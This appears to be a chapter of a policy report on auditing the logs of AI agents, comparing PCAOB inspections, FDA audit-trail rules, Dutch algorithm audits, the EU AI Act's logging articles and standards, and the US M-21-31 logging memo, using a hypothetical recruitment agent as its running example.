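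Firms don't always correct such faults after a warning. In 2024 the PCAOB decided, for 101 inspection reports, whether firms had resolved the criticisms of their quality control. In about 34% of these cases, the firm had not resolved at least one criticism, and the testing of controls was among the most frequent subjects.

### Why did the rate at the Big Four fall to 8%?

Most audit firms did much better in the 2025 inspections, which covered parts of 780 audits at 143 firms. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives these serious-deficiency rates.

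| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four in the US | 20% | 8% |
| Six US members of global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

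The Big Four's rate has changed a lot before. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reports 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023. Even so, a fall from 20% to 8% in one year is remarkable, and observers disagree about whether the audits improved or the inspections became less strict.

EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, the industry's association, also sees meaningful progress. Both have an obvious interest in describing the results as progress.

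The timing is better evidence for it. Rates began to fall in the 2024 inspections, under a previous board that was openly pressing firms to improve. PCAOB staff linked that fall to more in-person work, more training and closer supervision. Thomson Reuters reported that the acting chair announced in September 2025 that the large firms were improving again, months before the current chair took office in February 2026.

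*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) makes the case that inspections became milder. It calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year, and puts the odds that the fall from 20% to 8% was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Canadian Accountant puts the cuts at 9% of the budget and about 5% of the staff.

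The author also points out that the reports were dated from May 21 to July 22, 2026, whereas all four firms' reports had the same date a year earlier. Firms may challenge draft findings before the board, and the author suspects, but admits this is speculation, that some of them succeeded in having findings removed. The PCAOB did become less active in enforcement, which is separate from inspection. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 enforcement actions over audits before the change of chair in July 2025 and 5 after it.

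The calculation of 1 in 14,000 treats the inspected audits as random samples, but inspectors chose most of them by risk. It therefore doesn't rule out a change in which audits they chose. If they chose easier ones in 2025, the rate could have fallen without better auditing or more lenient inspectors. The PCAOB warns that its mix of audits changes and that results from different years are not necessarily comparable.

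The table also fits poorly with the idea that the PCAOB favoured the most influential firms. The rate fell most at mid-sized US firms, from 52% to 18%. A general loosening should also have lowered the rate at the non-US members of global networks, but that rate rose slightly. On the other hand, results did not improve similarly elsewhere in the world. Audit regulators in many countries found faults in 35% of the audits they inspected at the six largest networks, up from 34%, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

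Better auditing probably explains part of the fall, but nobody outside the PCAOB can say how much. The best evidence would be the draft reports, which would show whether the board removed findings. US law keeps those drafts confidential, though firms may show them to their clients' audit committees. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said the board was still working to identify the causes.

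Future years may be no easier to compare, because in the Bloomberg Law report *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), Logothetis proposes using the audit firms' own risk assessments to help choose what to inspect. A regulator that wanted to know whether agents' logs were improving would need to avoid this problem from the start, for example by reserving part of its inspections for a random sample of reasonable size and applying the same test to that sample every year.

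### IT weaknesses that companies report themselves

The material weaknesses that companies disclose are one source of evidence on the companies' own faults, as opposed to their auditors'. In October 2018 the retailer Costco reported a material weakness in its general IT controls over user access and program changes. Some users had overly broad rights in systems that support its financial reporting. Costco had found no resulting error in its accounts.

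Klamm and Watson (2009), in *SOX 404 Reported Internal Control Weaknesses*, studied 490 companies that disclosed material weaknesses in the first year of mandatory reporting. Companies with IT-related weaknesses also reported more weaknesses of other kinds and more misstatements. This could be because other controls depend on IT general controls, or because badly run companies have both problems. The study can't show how common IT weaknesses are among companies generally, because every company in it had disclosed a material weakness.

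Disclosures probably undercount IT weaknesses. People look for the cause of a wrong figure in the accounts, but they may not notice that an administrator has excessive rights until someone misuses them.

### Audit trails in drug manufacturing

Medicines regulators inspect companies' own systems and have worked for decades with a rule similar to a logging duty for agents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued 21 CFR Part 11, its rule on electronic records, in 1997. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that show the date and time when operators create, change or delete records. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record.

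Suppose a laboratory is testing whether a tablet contains at least 95% of its stated dose. An instrument draws a curve for a sample, and software calculates a result of 94% from the area under a peak. The analyst moves the line that marks the bottom of the peak, and the software now calculates 96%. There can be good scientific reasons for moving the line. A reviewer can see both results and ask for the reason if the audit trail was on, but otherwise sees only the passing result.

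The corresponding EU rule is Annex 11 to the guide on good manufacturing practice. Under the 2011 version, companies should consider, based on a risk assessment, building in an audit trail of relevant changes and deletions. They must also document the reason for each change and review the trails regularly. Part 11 is firmer about having a trail but doesn't expressly require companies to review it. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a three-month consultation on a much longer replacement for Annex 11. The draft has more detailed requirements for audit trails, including that companies keep them switched on and locked.

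FDA warning letters have described the same faults for years: laboratories that switched off audit trails, analysts who shared a password, and analysts with administrator rights who could delete their own results. The letters don't show how common these faults are, because the FDA chooses which factories to inspect partly by risk and sends warning letters only for the more serious violations.

Counting citations of Part 11 would not show how often audit trails fail. In 2003 the FDA announced that it would use discretion in enforcing several Part 11 requirements, including audit trails, while continuing to enforce its older manufacturing rules. An inspector who finds a trail switched off can therefore cite 21 CFR 211.68, which requires controls over who changes records in computer systems, without mentioning Part 11. But citations of 211.68 also cover many other computer faults, so a regulator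 would have to classify its findings by what went wrong as well as by the clause it cited.

A company can also keep an audit trail but never review it, and an auditor who checks only that the trail exists will miss this. In 2005, FDA inspectors found that laboratory staff at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, had replaced failing test results with passing ones. The laboratory's data system had audit trails, but the quality unit had not reviewed them. The company recalled its entire product line.

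The FDA's later guidance, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), recommends reviewing a record's audit trail at the same time as the record if the manufacturing rules set a time for that review, such as before a batch is released. It also recommends giving the administrator role to people who are not responsible for the content of the records. This can be hard for a small laboratory if only the main user of an instrument knows how to configure it.

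The UK's medicines regulator suggests a partial remedy in its *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018). If an administrator switches off or amends an audit trail, the company should keep a record of that action. In the recruitment example, a developer who turned off detailed logging for two hours would leave an entry with their name and the start and end times. The entry would be most useful if stored where the developer couldn't edit it. It wouldn't recover the missing details of 300 emails, but an auditor would know which two hours to check against the mail gateway.

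### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022) comes closer to AI agents, because the auditors applied IT general controls to software that makes or supports decisions about people. The court chose algorithms that were in use and affected citizens or businesses. The algorithms ranged from simple sets of rules to image analysis.

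The court tested them against its 2021 framework, which covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT general controls, and ethics. The IT general controls concern matters such as access rights, software changes and backups.

Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. Not all six failed on IT controls, since an algorithm could fall short on any part of the framework. For example, the police did not check for bias in an algorithm that predicts where and when incidents are likely.

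Outsourcing caused some of the failures. The National Office for Identity Data used an algorithm to judge the quality of passport photographs, and the Directorate-General for Migration used one to check whether asylum seekers had registered before. Both outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing with the supplier on who was responsible for what. The identity office couldn't verify for itself whether the algorithm judged photographs correctly.

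A company that buys an agent could easily end up in the same position. If the vendor runs the harness and stores the log, the company needs a contract that specifies who may edit the log, who approves changes and what evidence the vendor must hand over. Without one, the company may be unable to answer an auditor's questions even if the vendor's controls are good.

Three passes out of nine is weak evidence about Dutch government algorithms in general. The court did not choose the nine at random, and even a random sample of that size would be consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

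The court's *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. The report is an inventory based on what the organisations reported, so it doesn't show whether the controls that failed in 2022 had improved.

### Faults that recur

The evidence is good enough to decide what an auditor of agents should test for, but not to predict how many agents will fail. Inspectors mostly chose cases they expected to be risky, and they published serious faults more fully than minor ones. The number of examples of a fault also depends on how hard inspectors looked for it.

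| Fault | Evidence | Whose fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tests whether a system's report is complete | PCAOB examples from 2024; among the most common serious deficiencies at BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025, according to Ho and Flook | Auditors |
| An approval exists, but nobody knows what the reviewer checked | PCAOB examples from 2024 | Auditors |
| Testing stops before the end of the period | PCAOB example from 2024 | Auditors |
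| Users have excessive rights or share accounts | Costco's disclosure; FDA warning letters | Companies |
| The audit trail is off, or nobody reads it | FDA warning letters; Able Laboratories | Companies |
| Nobody has settled who controls an outsourced system | Two of the nine Dutch algorithms | Government bodies |

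## The EU AI Act's logging duties and the standards being written for them

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its logging duties cover only the systems it classes as high-risk. These duties appear in six articles and fall on two kinds of organisation, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority.

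None of the duties applies yet, so regulators have no findings to publish about them, unlike the PCAOB and the FDA, which publish findings about the duties they enforce. But an auditor can already ask the usual questions about the text: what is the criterion, what is the population, what counts as evidence, and what counts as a deviation?

### When a recruitment agent is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. One is recruitment, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example. Using an agent to score job applications therefore makes it high-risk. The logging duties would normally not apply if the company used the same model and harness to sort supplier invoices.

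The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task such as converting applications to a common format. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning, and an authority can ask to see it. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and scoring applicants' suitability almost certainly counts as profiling. Annex III covers systems that evaluate candidates even if a recruiter approves every rejection.

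A company that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer. If it buys a recruitment agent from a vendor, the vendor is the provider. If it prompts a general-purpose office agent to screen job applications, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, because it has changed the system's purpose. The original vendor must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Many vendors will presumably add this restriction to their terms.

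### Dates, and what the 2026 amendments changed

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

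The Regulation left the wording of Articles 12, 13, 14, 19, 21 and 26 unchanged, but some of its other provisions affect who must keep logs. A high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date falls under the Act only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change. According to the preamble, if one unit was lawfully marketed before the relevant date, the same rule applies to later units of the same type and model. A vendor that sold a single copy of its recruitment agent in November 2027 could apparently keep selling the same design to private companies for years without any duty to log.

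It is hard to say when an agent's design has changed significantly. The company may edit the prompt every week, and the vendor may replace the model twice a year. Anyone verifying that such an agent still qualifies for the exemption needs a reliable history of its changes, but the Act does not require anyone to keep one for an exempt agent.

The Commission may limit how several articles, including those on logging, apply to regulated products where product law already gives equivalent protection. The logging articles no longer apply to AI in machinery, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Neither change affects an AI agent used for recruitment.

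### Six duties in an auditor's terms

The table applies the duties to the recruitment agent. Articles 19 and 26(6) share a row because they impose nearly the same duty on the provider and the deployer.

| Criterion | Population | Evidence | A clear deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12(1): the system can log events automatically | Every version of the agent | A test run of each version | A version that cannot log |
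| Article 12(2): the system can record events relevant to three purposes | Every kind of event that matters for those purposes | The provider's reasons for its choice of events, compared with test runs | Hard to define, except in extreme cases |
| Article 13: the instructions explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs | Every edition of the instructions | A newcomer uses them to find out who approved an email | A field that the instructions don't explain |
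| Articles 19 and 26(6): keep the generated logs for at least six months | Every entry generated in the past six months | Deletion settings, and entries retrieved for randomly chosen days | An entry deleted after four months without a legal reason |
| Article 21: the provider gives authorities access to the logs | Every reasoned request | The request, the reply and the files | A refusal, or a file with days missing |
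| Article 72: the provider collects and analyses performance data under a written plan | Every activity in the plan | The plan and the dated results | A monthly analysis that nobody did |

The Act sets no tolerable rate for any of them. In principle, a single entry deleted too early is a breach.

### Article 12: the ability to log

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. An auditor would call this a design requirement, since a harness with a logging switch meets it even when the switch is off.

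Any duty to keep detailed logging on must come from another provision. The most likely source is Article 26, which requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions and monitor its operation. A developer who turns detailed logging off for two hours puts the company in breach if the instructions require it to stay on. If the instructions don't mention it, it is hard to identify a provision the company has broken.

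The second paragraph requires that the system be able to record events relevant to three purposes. The first is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification. According to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a substantial modification is a later change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A vendor's switch to a new model might qualify. The other two purposes are to help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market and to help the deployer monitor its operation.

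"Relevant" is the only criterion for choosing which events to log. It almost certainly covers the draft rejection that mentioned an applicant's health, because that draft points to possible discrimination. It is less clear whether it covers every query to the staff database or the time the recruiter spent looking at a draft before approving it.

Published readings of the paragraph differ in emphasis. AAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, which offers engineers a way to implement the article, maps a log of the model's inferences to all three purposes. In the Spanish supervisory agency's example of a staff-promotion system, the log also records who did what in the system, what the company decided in response to each evaluation, and why. An agent's provider that followed the first reading could log every exchange with the model and still have no record of a recruiter's approval.

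The third paragraph is much more specific, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, meaning systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Their logs must at least be able to show:

- when each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

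An auditor could draw 59 uses from such a log and check each one for these items. An entry without an end time is a deviation, and the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the missing time is relevant. The last item also provides evidence of whether the deployer followed Article 14(5), which generally forbids acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act specifies no corresponding field for a recruiter's approval of a rejection.

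The list requires the input data only for searches that produced a match. That is understandable given how many passers-by a camera records, but it means an auditor can't use the log to find people the system failed to recognise. The list also specifies what an entry must contain without ensuring that every use has one.

### Keeping logs for six months

activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26* show how similar the two retention duties are. Provider and deployer must each keep the logs that the system generates automatically, for a period appropriate to its purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Both duties apply only to the extent that the logs are "under their control".

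The six-month minimum is the easiest part of the Act's logging rules to test, but it covers only the logs that the system generated. If the harness writes only 119 entries for 120 rejection emails, a company that keeps all 119 for six months has complied with Article 26(6). The missing entry may not breach Article 12 either, since the system can record such emails and failed to do so only once. No provision explicitly requires an entry for every event. A regulator could still argue that a log with missing entries doesn't provide the "level of traceability" that Article 12 aims at, and might win.

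None of these articles mentions alteration either. If an administrator added an approver's name to an old entry, the log would be falsified, but the company would still have kept a log for six months. A court would presumably not accept this as keeping the log, although it would have to read a ban on alteration into the word "keep".

"Under their control" is harder to apply than the time limit. A vendor that hosts the agent and stores its log has the duty, and the company may have none. If the company runs the agent on its own servers, the positions are reversed. Third parties, such as the model's vendor or the firm that runs the mail gateway, may also hold an agent's records. The Act doesn't specify whether a contractual right to download a log counts as control of it. Article 25(4) partly fills this gap by requiring providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and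 technical access that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments made a breach of that duty punishable by a fine. The duty doesn't apply to suppliers of free and open-source tools, which include many harnesses.

A duty to keep automatically generated logs may also not extend to content stored outside them, such as the text of the email in entry 41. A company that deleted the text early to protect the applicant's privacy might therefore still comply.

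Six months is also short compared with the Act's other periods. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after marketing the system, so the records of an agent's design will usually outlast the logs of its behavior. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for some AI systems, has up to five years to act on an infringement. A company can keep its logs longer, and the words "appropriate to the intended purpose" may require it to, but it has to work out the appropriate period itself.

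### Monitoring, and access for the authorities

Article 72 may be more useful to an auditor than Article 12. It requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data, from deployers or other sources, on how the system performs throughout its life. An auditor can compare that plan with what the provider did. The mail gateway's list of messages would count as one of these other sources, so a provider could include the daily comparison of emails in its plan, though nothing obliges it to.

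The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for these plans. Under the 2026 amendments, it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, three months before the duties begin for recruitment agents. If the template includes a question about how providers check that their logs are complete, it could cover much of what Article 12 omits.

Article 21 gives authorities access to logs under the provider's control if they make a reasoned request, but it sets no deadline. Deployers have only a general duty to cooperate with authorities. Supplying incomplete or misleading information is punishable, but an authority would usually have to compare a log with a second record to notice that it is incomplete.

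### Who checks, and what a breach can cost

For recruitment agents, the Act prescribes internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process, and then declares that the system conforms. Nobody outside the provider has to examine the agent's log before the agent goes on sale.

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess systems before they go on the market. According to the amending Regulation, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may currently need assessment by a notified body. AI in regulated products may need it too. The amendments also introduced a code for bodies that want to assess "Agentic AI", in a category for emerging technologies. A body with that code might assess an agent in a medical device, but the Act doesn't require a notified body to assess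 a recruitment agent.

Internal control could still be rigorous if the provider tested the log instead of just describing it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into two kinds of verification activity, tests of how a system behaves and checks on processes and documents. One of its process checks for human oversight is to ensure that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions. A provider could carry out this check by confirming that the harness has a hash chain, even though Dai and colleagues' falsified records all had valid hash chains.

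After the system is on the market, a national market surveillance authority supervises it. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises it instead if the same company, or group of companies, developed both the model and the system. For example, the AI Office supervises a model developer that sells its own recruitment agent. A national authority supervises a small firm that builds a similar agent on the same model, as well as ordinary employers that use either agent.

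The AI Office can inspect premises, copy records, question staff, and appoint outside auditors. It can also order a company to retain any data needed to assess compliance. Such an order could protect logs whose six-month retention period would otherwise end during an investigation, but not entries the company had already deleted.

Providers and deployers that breach their main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers are €7.5 million and 1%. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit in each case is the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendments extended this to somewhat larger firms. How well these fines deter companies depends on whether an authority can prove a breach.

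### The two standards

A technical standard could supply the criteria that Article 12(2) lacks. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for the Act's high-risk requirements. A finished standard becomes a harmonised standard if the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that conforms to it then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Providers may also demonstrate compliance without using the standard.

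Two standards on logging are in preparation. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical foundation and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. An annex to the European standard matches it to the Act's requirements, and the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements matched there.

| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
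|---|---|---|
| Scope | Common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems | Terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for logging, mainly for providers, in any sector |
| Stage | Vote on the draft from November 2025 to February 2026; final draft by June 2026 | Draft out for comment in May 2026 |
| Main clauses | Use of logs, design, triggers, information to log, storage and access | Choice of events, implementation, events to log, biometric identification, documentation |
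| Legal effect | None by itself, but prEN 18229-1 incorporates parts of it by reference | Presumption of conformity, if the Commission cites it |

The requirements in both drafts are behind a paywall. The free sample of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), prEN 18229-1, ends partway through the definitions. The requirements begin at clause 5, so the public can see only their headings. The free preview of ISO/IEC 24970 contains no requirements.

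Judging by the headings, Clause 5.5 follows Article 12(2) closely, with separate parts on hazardous situations, substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and monitoring by the deployer. Another clause covers how to identify events to log and when to reassess the choice. If it requires providers to write down a list of events, auditors will be able to test against that list. No heading mentions completeness. The sections on storage, retention and "log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy" all start on page 13, as does the next clause, so any requirements for protecting logs must be brief.

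VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970. The final standard may differ, and VDE, a German engineering association, sells advice on the subject. According to the summary, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention must all trigger log entries. For errors, the log must include the failed operation, any retries, and whether the system escalated the problem to a person. The error rule would cover an email that the agent resent after a lost connection. Whether it would cover the draft that the harness blocked for mentioning an applicant's health is less clear, because the filter worked and nothing failed.

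The draft also requires rules on who may read, write or delete logs, but it prescribes no fixed format, so two recruitment agents could both conform to it and produce logs that need different scripts to analyse. VDE's summary does not mention comparing the log with an outside record.

Even a good European standard would give deployers little help. The presumption of conformity covers the requirements for the system itself, such as Article 12, but not a deployer's duty to keep logs. The Commission must issue separate guidelines on the deployer's duties.

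### Spain's guidance

*Guia de registros* (2025), published by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, is one of the most detailed official documents on the Act's logging duties so far. It grew out of a pilot scheme in which companies worked with the authorities to apply the Act. The guide isn't binding, but according to AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Spanish guides will serve as a basis for the Commission's own, so its gaps may matter beyond Spain.

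AESIA recommends starting from the measures the provider has adopted against each risk. The provider decides whether each measure needs a log entry as evidence, and documents the decision. It then sets the log's purpose and scope, designs the fields and names the people responsible. In the recruitment example, the filter that blocks references to health is a measure against discrimination. The provider would have to decide whether each block needs an entry, and if it decided against one, an auditor could later ask why.

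The guide lists 19 kinds of information that logs often contain, including the model's version and settings, the source of the input data, the outputs, and links to other logs. It suggests that someone independent of the system's development and administration should capture the logs, a segregation of duties that auditors already expect. Deleting a log should require authorisation and leave a record.

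AESIA also wants logs to be accurate and complete, but doesn't explain how to test for completeness. To find errors, it advises monitoring the system and analysing the logged data for patterns, which is unlikely to reveal a missing entry.

### Should the law list the events?

One argument for open wording is that the Act covers very different systems. Another of AESIA's examples is a system that administers insulin, whose log contains doses and blood glucose levels. No single list of events would suit both that system and a recruitment agent. A list could also become outdated. One written for AI systems that take an input and return a prediction would probably have required the input, the output and the model version. It might have left out blocked tool calls and retries, which the word "events" covers without amendment. Providers would also have an incentive to log only what was on the list,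 and a long list could force companies to store personal data that serves no purpose.

The objection is that open wording may make compliance impossible to determine. If the Act doesn't define "relevant", the provider has to, and under internal control the same provider then judges whether its logs meet that definition. To impose a fine, an authority has to show that an unlogged event was relevant, and the provider may have a reasonable argument that it wasn't. Careless providers therefore risk little, and cautious ones may log too much. The EU's timetable gives the objection some support, since legislators postponed all the high-risk requirements partly because the standards meant to explain them were late.

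One compromise is to keep the open purposes but require each provider to publish or deposit its list of events before the system goes into use. Any auditor could then identify a missing entry for a listed event as a deviation. A provider could still write a short list to make compliance easy, so an authority would need the power to reject it. This approach is close to what AESIA recommends and would keep most of the flexibility.

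But the dispute over open wording concerns only which events belong in the log, not whether the log is complete. Even the specific list for biometric systems doesn't address completeness. For an auditor to check it, a rule would have to name an independent record to compare with the log, and it could do so whether its list of events was open or closed.

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, eight times the EU AI Act's minimum. New York City instead requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit compares selection rates between groups and can reveal discrimination without a log of each step.

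### A log can satisfy Article 12 and still be useless for oversight

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, which includes understanding and overriding its output and stopping the system. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log can meet the literal requirements of Article 12 and still fail to support this oversight.

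Janssen's argument concerns yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether protected data left a company or whether a person could have intervened. To support such a finding, a record must classify events in the law's terms, for example by marking a piece of text as health data. It must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as where the text came from or whether someone's authority was valid at the time.

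One of Janssen's examples involves two agents at the same firm. The first is allowed to read confidential files about a pending deal, and the second is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The firm has a problem if information from the files ends up in a message, but a plain log shows only a permitted read and a permitted message, with no connection between them.

Entry 41 has a similar weakness. It shows that m.ortiz approved the email, but not whether ortiz still had the authority to refuse it that morning, or whether the harness would have held the email if nobody had answered. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes a related point in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* about companies that offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It says the evidence should instead include a named reviewer, that person's authority, what triggers an intervention,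 and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

Janssen's logic is sound, but the conclusion follows almost directly from defining a plain log as one that lacks the necessary information. Nian and colleagues proved much the same about missing fields. In practice, the log doesn't have to contain everything, because an auditor can also check the history of ortiz's access rights or a test of the harness's block. But the company must then keep those other records for as long as the log, and the retention duty in Article 26(6) doesn't cover them.

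It is still an open question whether experts fail without the extra information. To test this, Janssen plans to give the same cases to three panels. The first will see a plain log, the second will also see where the data came from, and the third will see all of this plus the legal categories. If the first panel does as well as the third, Janssen accepts that the criterion is false or trivial in that setting. The July 2026 version of the paper reports no results.

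*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) raises a different problem, that agents scatter a decision over several components. The paper rates how fully different systems produce six kinds of evidence without additional work, such as the logic of a decision, its context and any human override. A system of fixed rules fully supplies five of the six, while one in which agents delegate tasks to one another fully supplies none, partly because each agent has its own context and timestamps, which nobody coordinates.

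These ratings are Solozobov's own judgments, based on a framework from the same author's earlier papers, not measurements of working systems. Some seem too pessimistic. The paper rates records of overrides as unobtainable in such systems however much logging a company adds, but a harness that blocks every unapproved email can record each approval and refusal. The paper excludes simpler single agents with fixed ways of using tools, which may have only some of these problems.

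The recruitment agent has at least one of them, even though it works alone. The evidence for one rejection is spread across the harness's log, the approval software, the staff database, the mail gateway and perhaps the model vendor's files. Several companies may control these records, and no article of the Act requires those companies to use a common identifier or clock. In entry 41, the approval is timestamped 15 seconds before the harness recorded the email. If the approval software's clock was 20 seconds slow, the email went out before anyone had approved it.

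## The US federal logging order of 2021: detailed requirements, missed deadlines

The EU AI Act leaves providers to decide which events are relevant, and it doesn't require different records to use synchronized clocks. A 2021 US government order specified which events to log and which clock to use, along with fields, storage periods and deadlines. Two years later, 17 of 23 major civilian agencies had not met even its lowest requirements.

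The order followed the SolarWinds intrusion, in which a foreign attacker breached a company whose network software was widely used across the federal government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' information security, issued the order as memorandum M-21-31. *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*, from OMB's acting director (Young, 2021), gave agencies two years to comply in full.

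### What the memo required

The memo lists nearly 60 kinds of log and gives each a criticality from 0 to 3, where 0 marks the logs most useful for detecting an attack. To reach tier 1, an agency had to keep all the logs of criticality 0 and follow rules on matters such as timestamps and log protection. Tier 2 added the logs of criticality 1 and 2, and tier 3 added those of criticality 3.

Where applicable, each entry needed an accurate timestamp, a device identifier, a session or transaction ID, source and destination addresses and a status code. Where appropriate, it also needed the user's name and the command. Timestamps had to follow one format, down to the millisecond, with a GPS clock as the preferred reference. An approval system whose clock runs 20 seconds slow clearly deviates from a rule like this.

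Agencies had to keep nearly every kind of log for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper cold storage, far longer than the six months in the EU AI Act. The main exception was full recordings of network traffic, which they had to keep for only 72 hours.

The memo was also stricter than the Act about protecting logs. Agencies had to verify that logging was on, restrict access to people with a job-related need, and check closed files against their hashes throughout the retention period. If logging stopped unexpectedly, an alert had to go out in near real time and someone had to investigate. These rules would catch a harness that stopped logging altogether, but probably not one that logged only 119 of 120 emails.

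If the recruitment company were a federal agency, it would have needed a log that the harness didn't write from the start. One of the memo's examples at criticality 0 is an email server's log of the sender, recipients and subject of every message. The harness's own log would probably have counted as an application's transaction log, which the memo placed at criticality 2. So the agency would have had both logs by tier 2, but would not have had to compare them.

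### Where the agencies stood in August 2023

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) gives the position at the final deadline for the 23 civilian agencies it reviewed.

| Tier | Logging requirements met | Deadline | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | Highest criticality missing or only partly met | None | 17 |
| 1, basic | Highest criticality | August 27, 2022 | 3 |
| 2, intermediate | Highest and intermediate criticality | February 27, 2023 | 0 |
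| 3, advanced | All levels | August 27, 2023 | 3 |

The three agencies at tier 3 were the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration.

GAO took these numbers from information held by OMB. It also read agencies' gap analyses and plans and interviewed their officials, but it doesn't mention testing any logs when it describes its methods. In an auditor's terms, this is inquiry and some inspection, with no reperformance. The memo had told agencies to assess their own maturity, so the ratings presumably came from the agencies themselves. If so, the 17 low ratings are fairly credible, and stronger evidence than the three high ones, because few agencies would gain from calling their own logging ineffective, although some may have hoped for more money.

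Agencies named three main obstacles to preparing for cyber incidents: too few staff, technical difficulties with logging, and limits on sharing threat information. The third concerned matters such as moving indicators of an attack from classified networks to unclassified ones, and had little to do with the logging deadlines.

The agencies' difficulties with logging itself mostly involved money and the volume of logs. Officials at 17 of the 23 agencies cited funding or resource constraints, and 17 agencies needed more storage. Twelve had gaps in their technology or older systems that were hard to adapt, and eight cited staffing. One agency was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and expected to need 70. Another estimated that it would take more than nine years to reach the tiers unless it got enough extra money for contractors.

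### Did the order ask for too much?

There is a strong case that the memo required too much too soon. The Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited their success to work they had begun before the memo, which suggests that two years was too short for an agency starting from little. The tiers also spread out the work less than their names imply, because more than a third of the listed kinds of log were in tier 1, including those from Windows, Apple and Linux computers and from the three largest cloud services. The memo also set the same retention period for almost everything. For example, an agency had to keep changes to its spam filter's dictionary for as long as records of who used an administrator's account.

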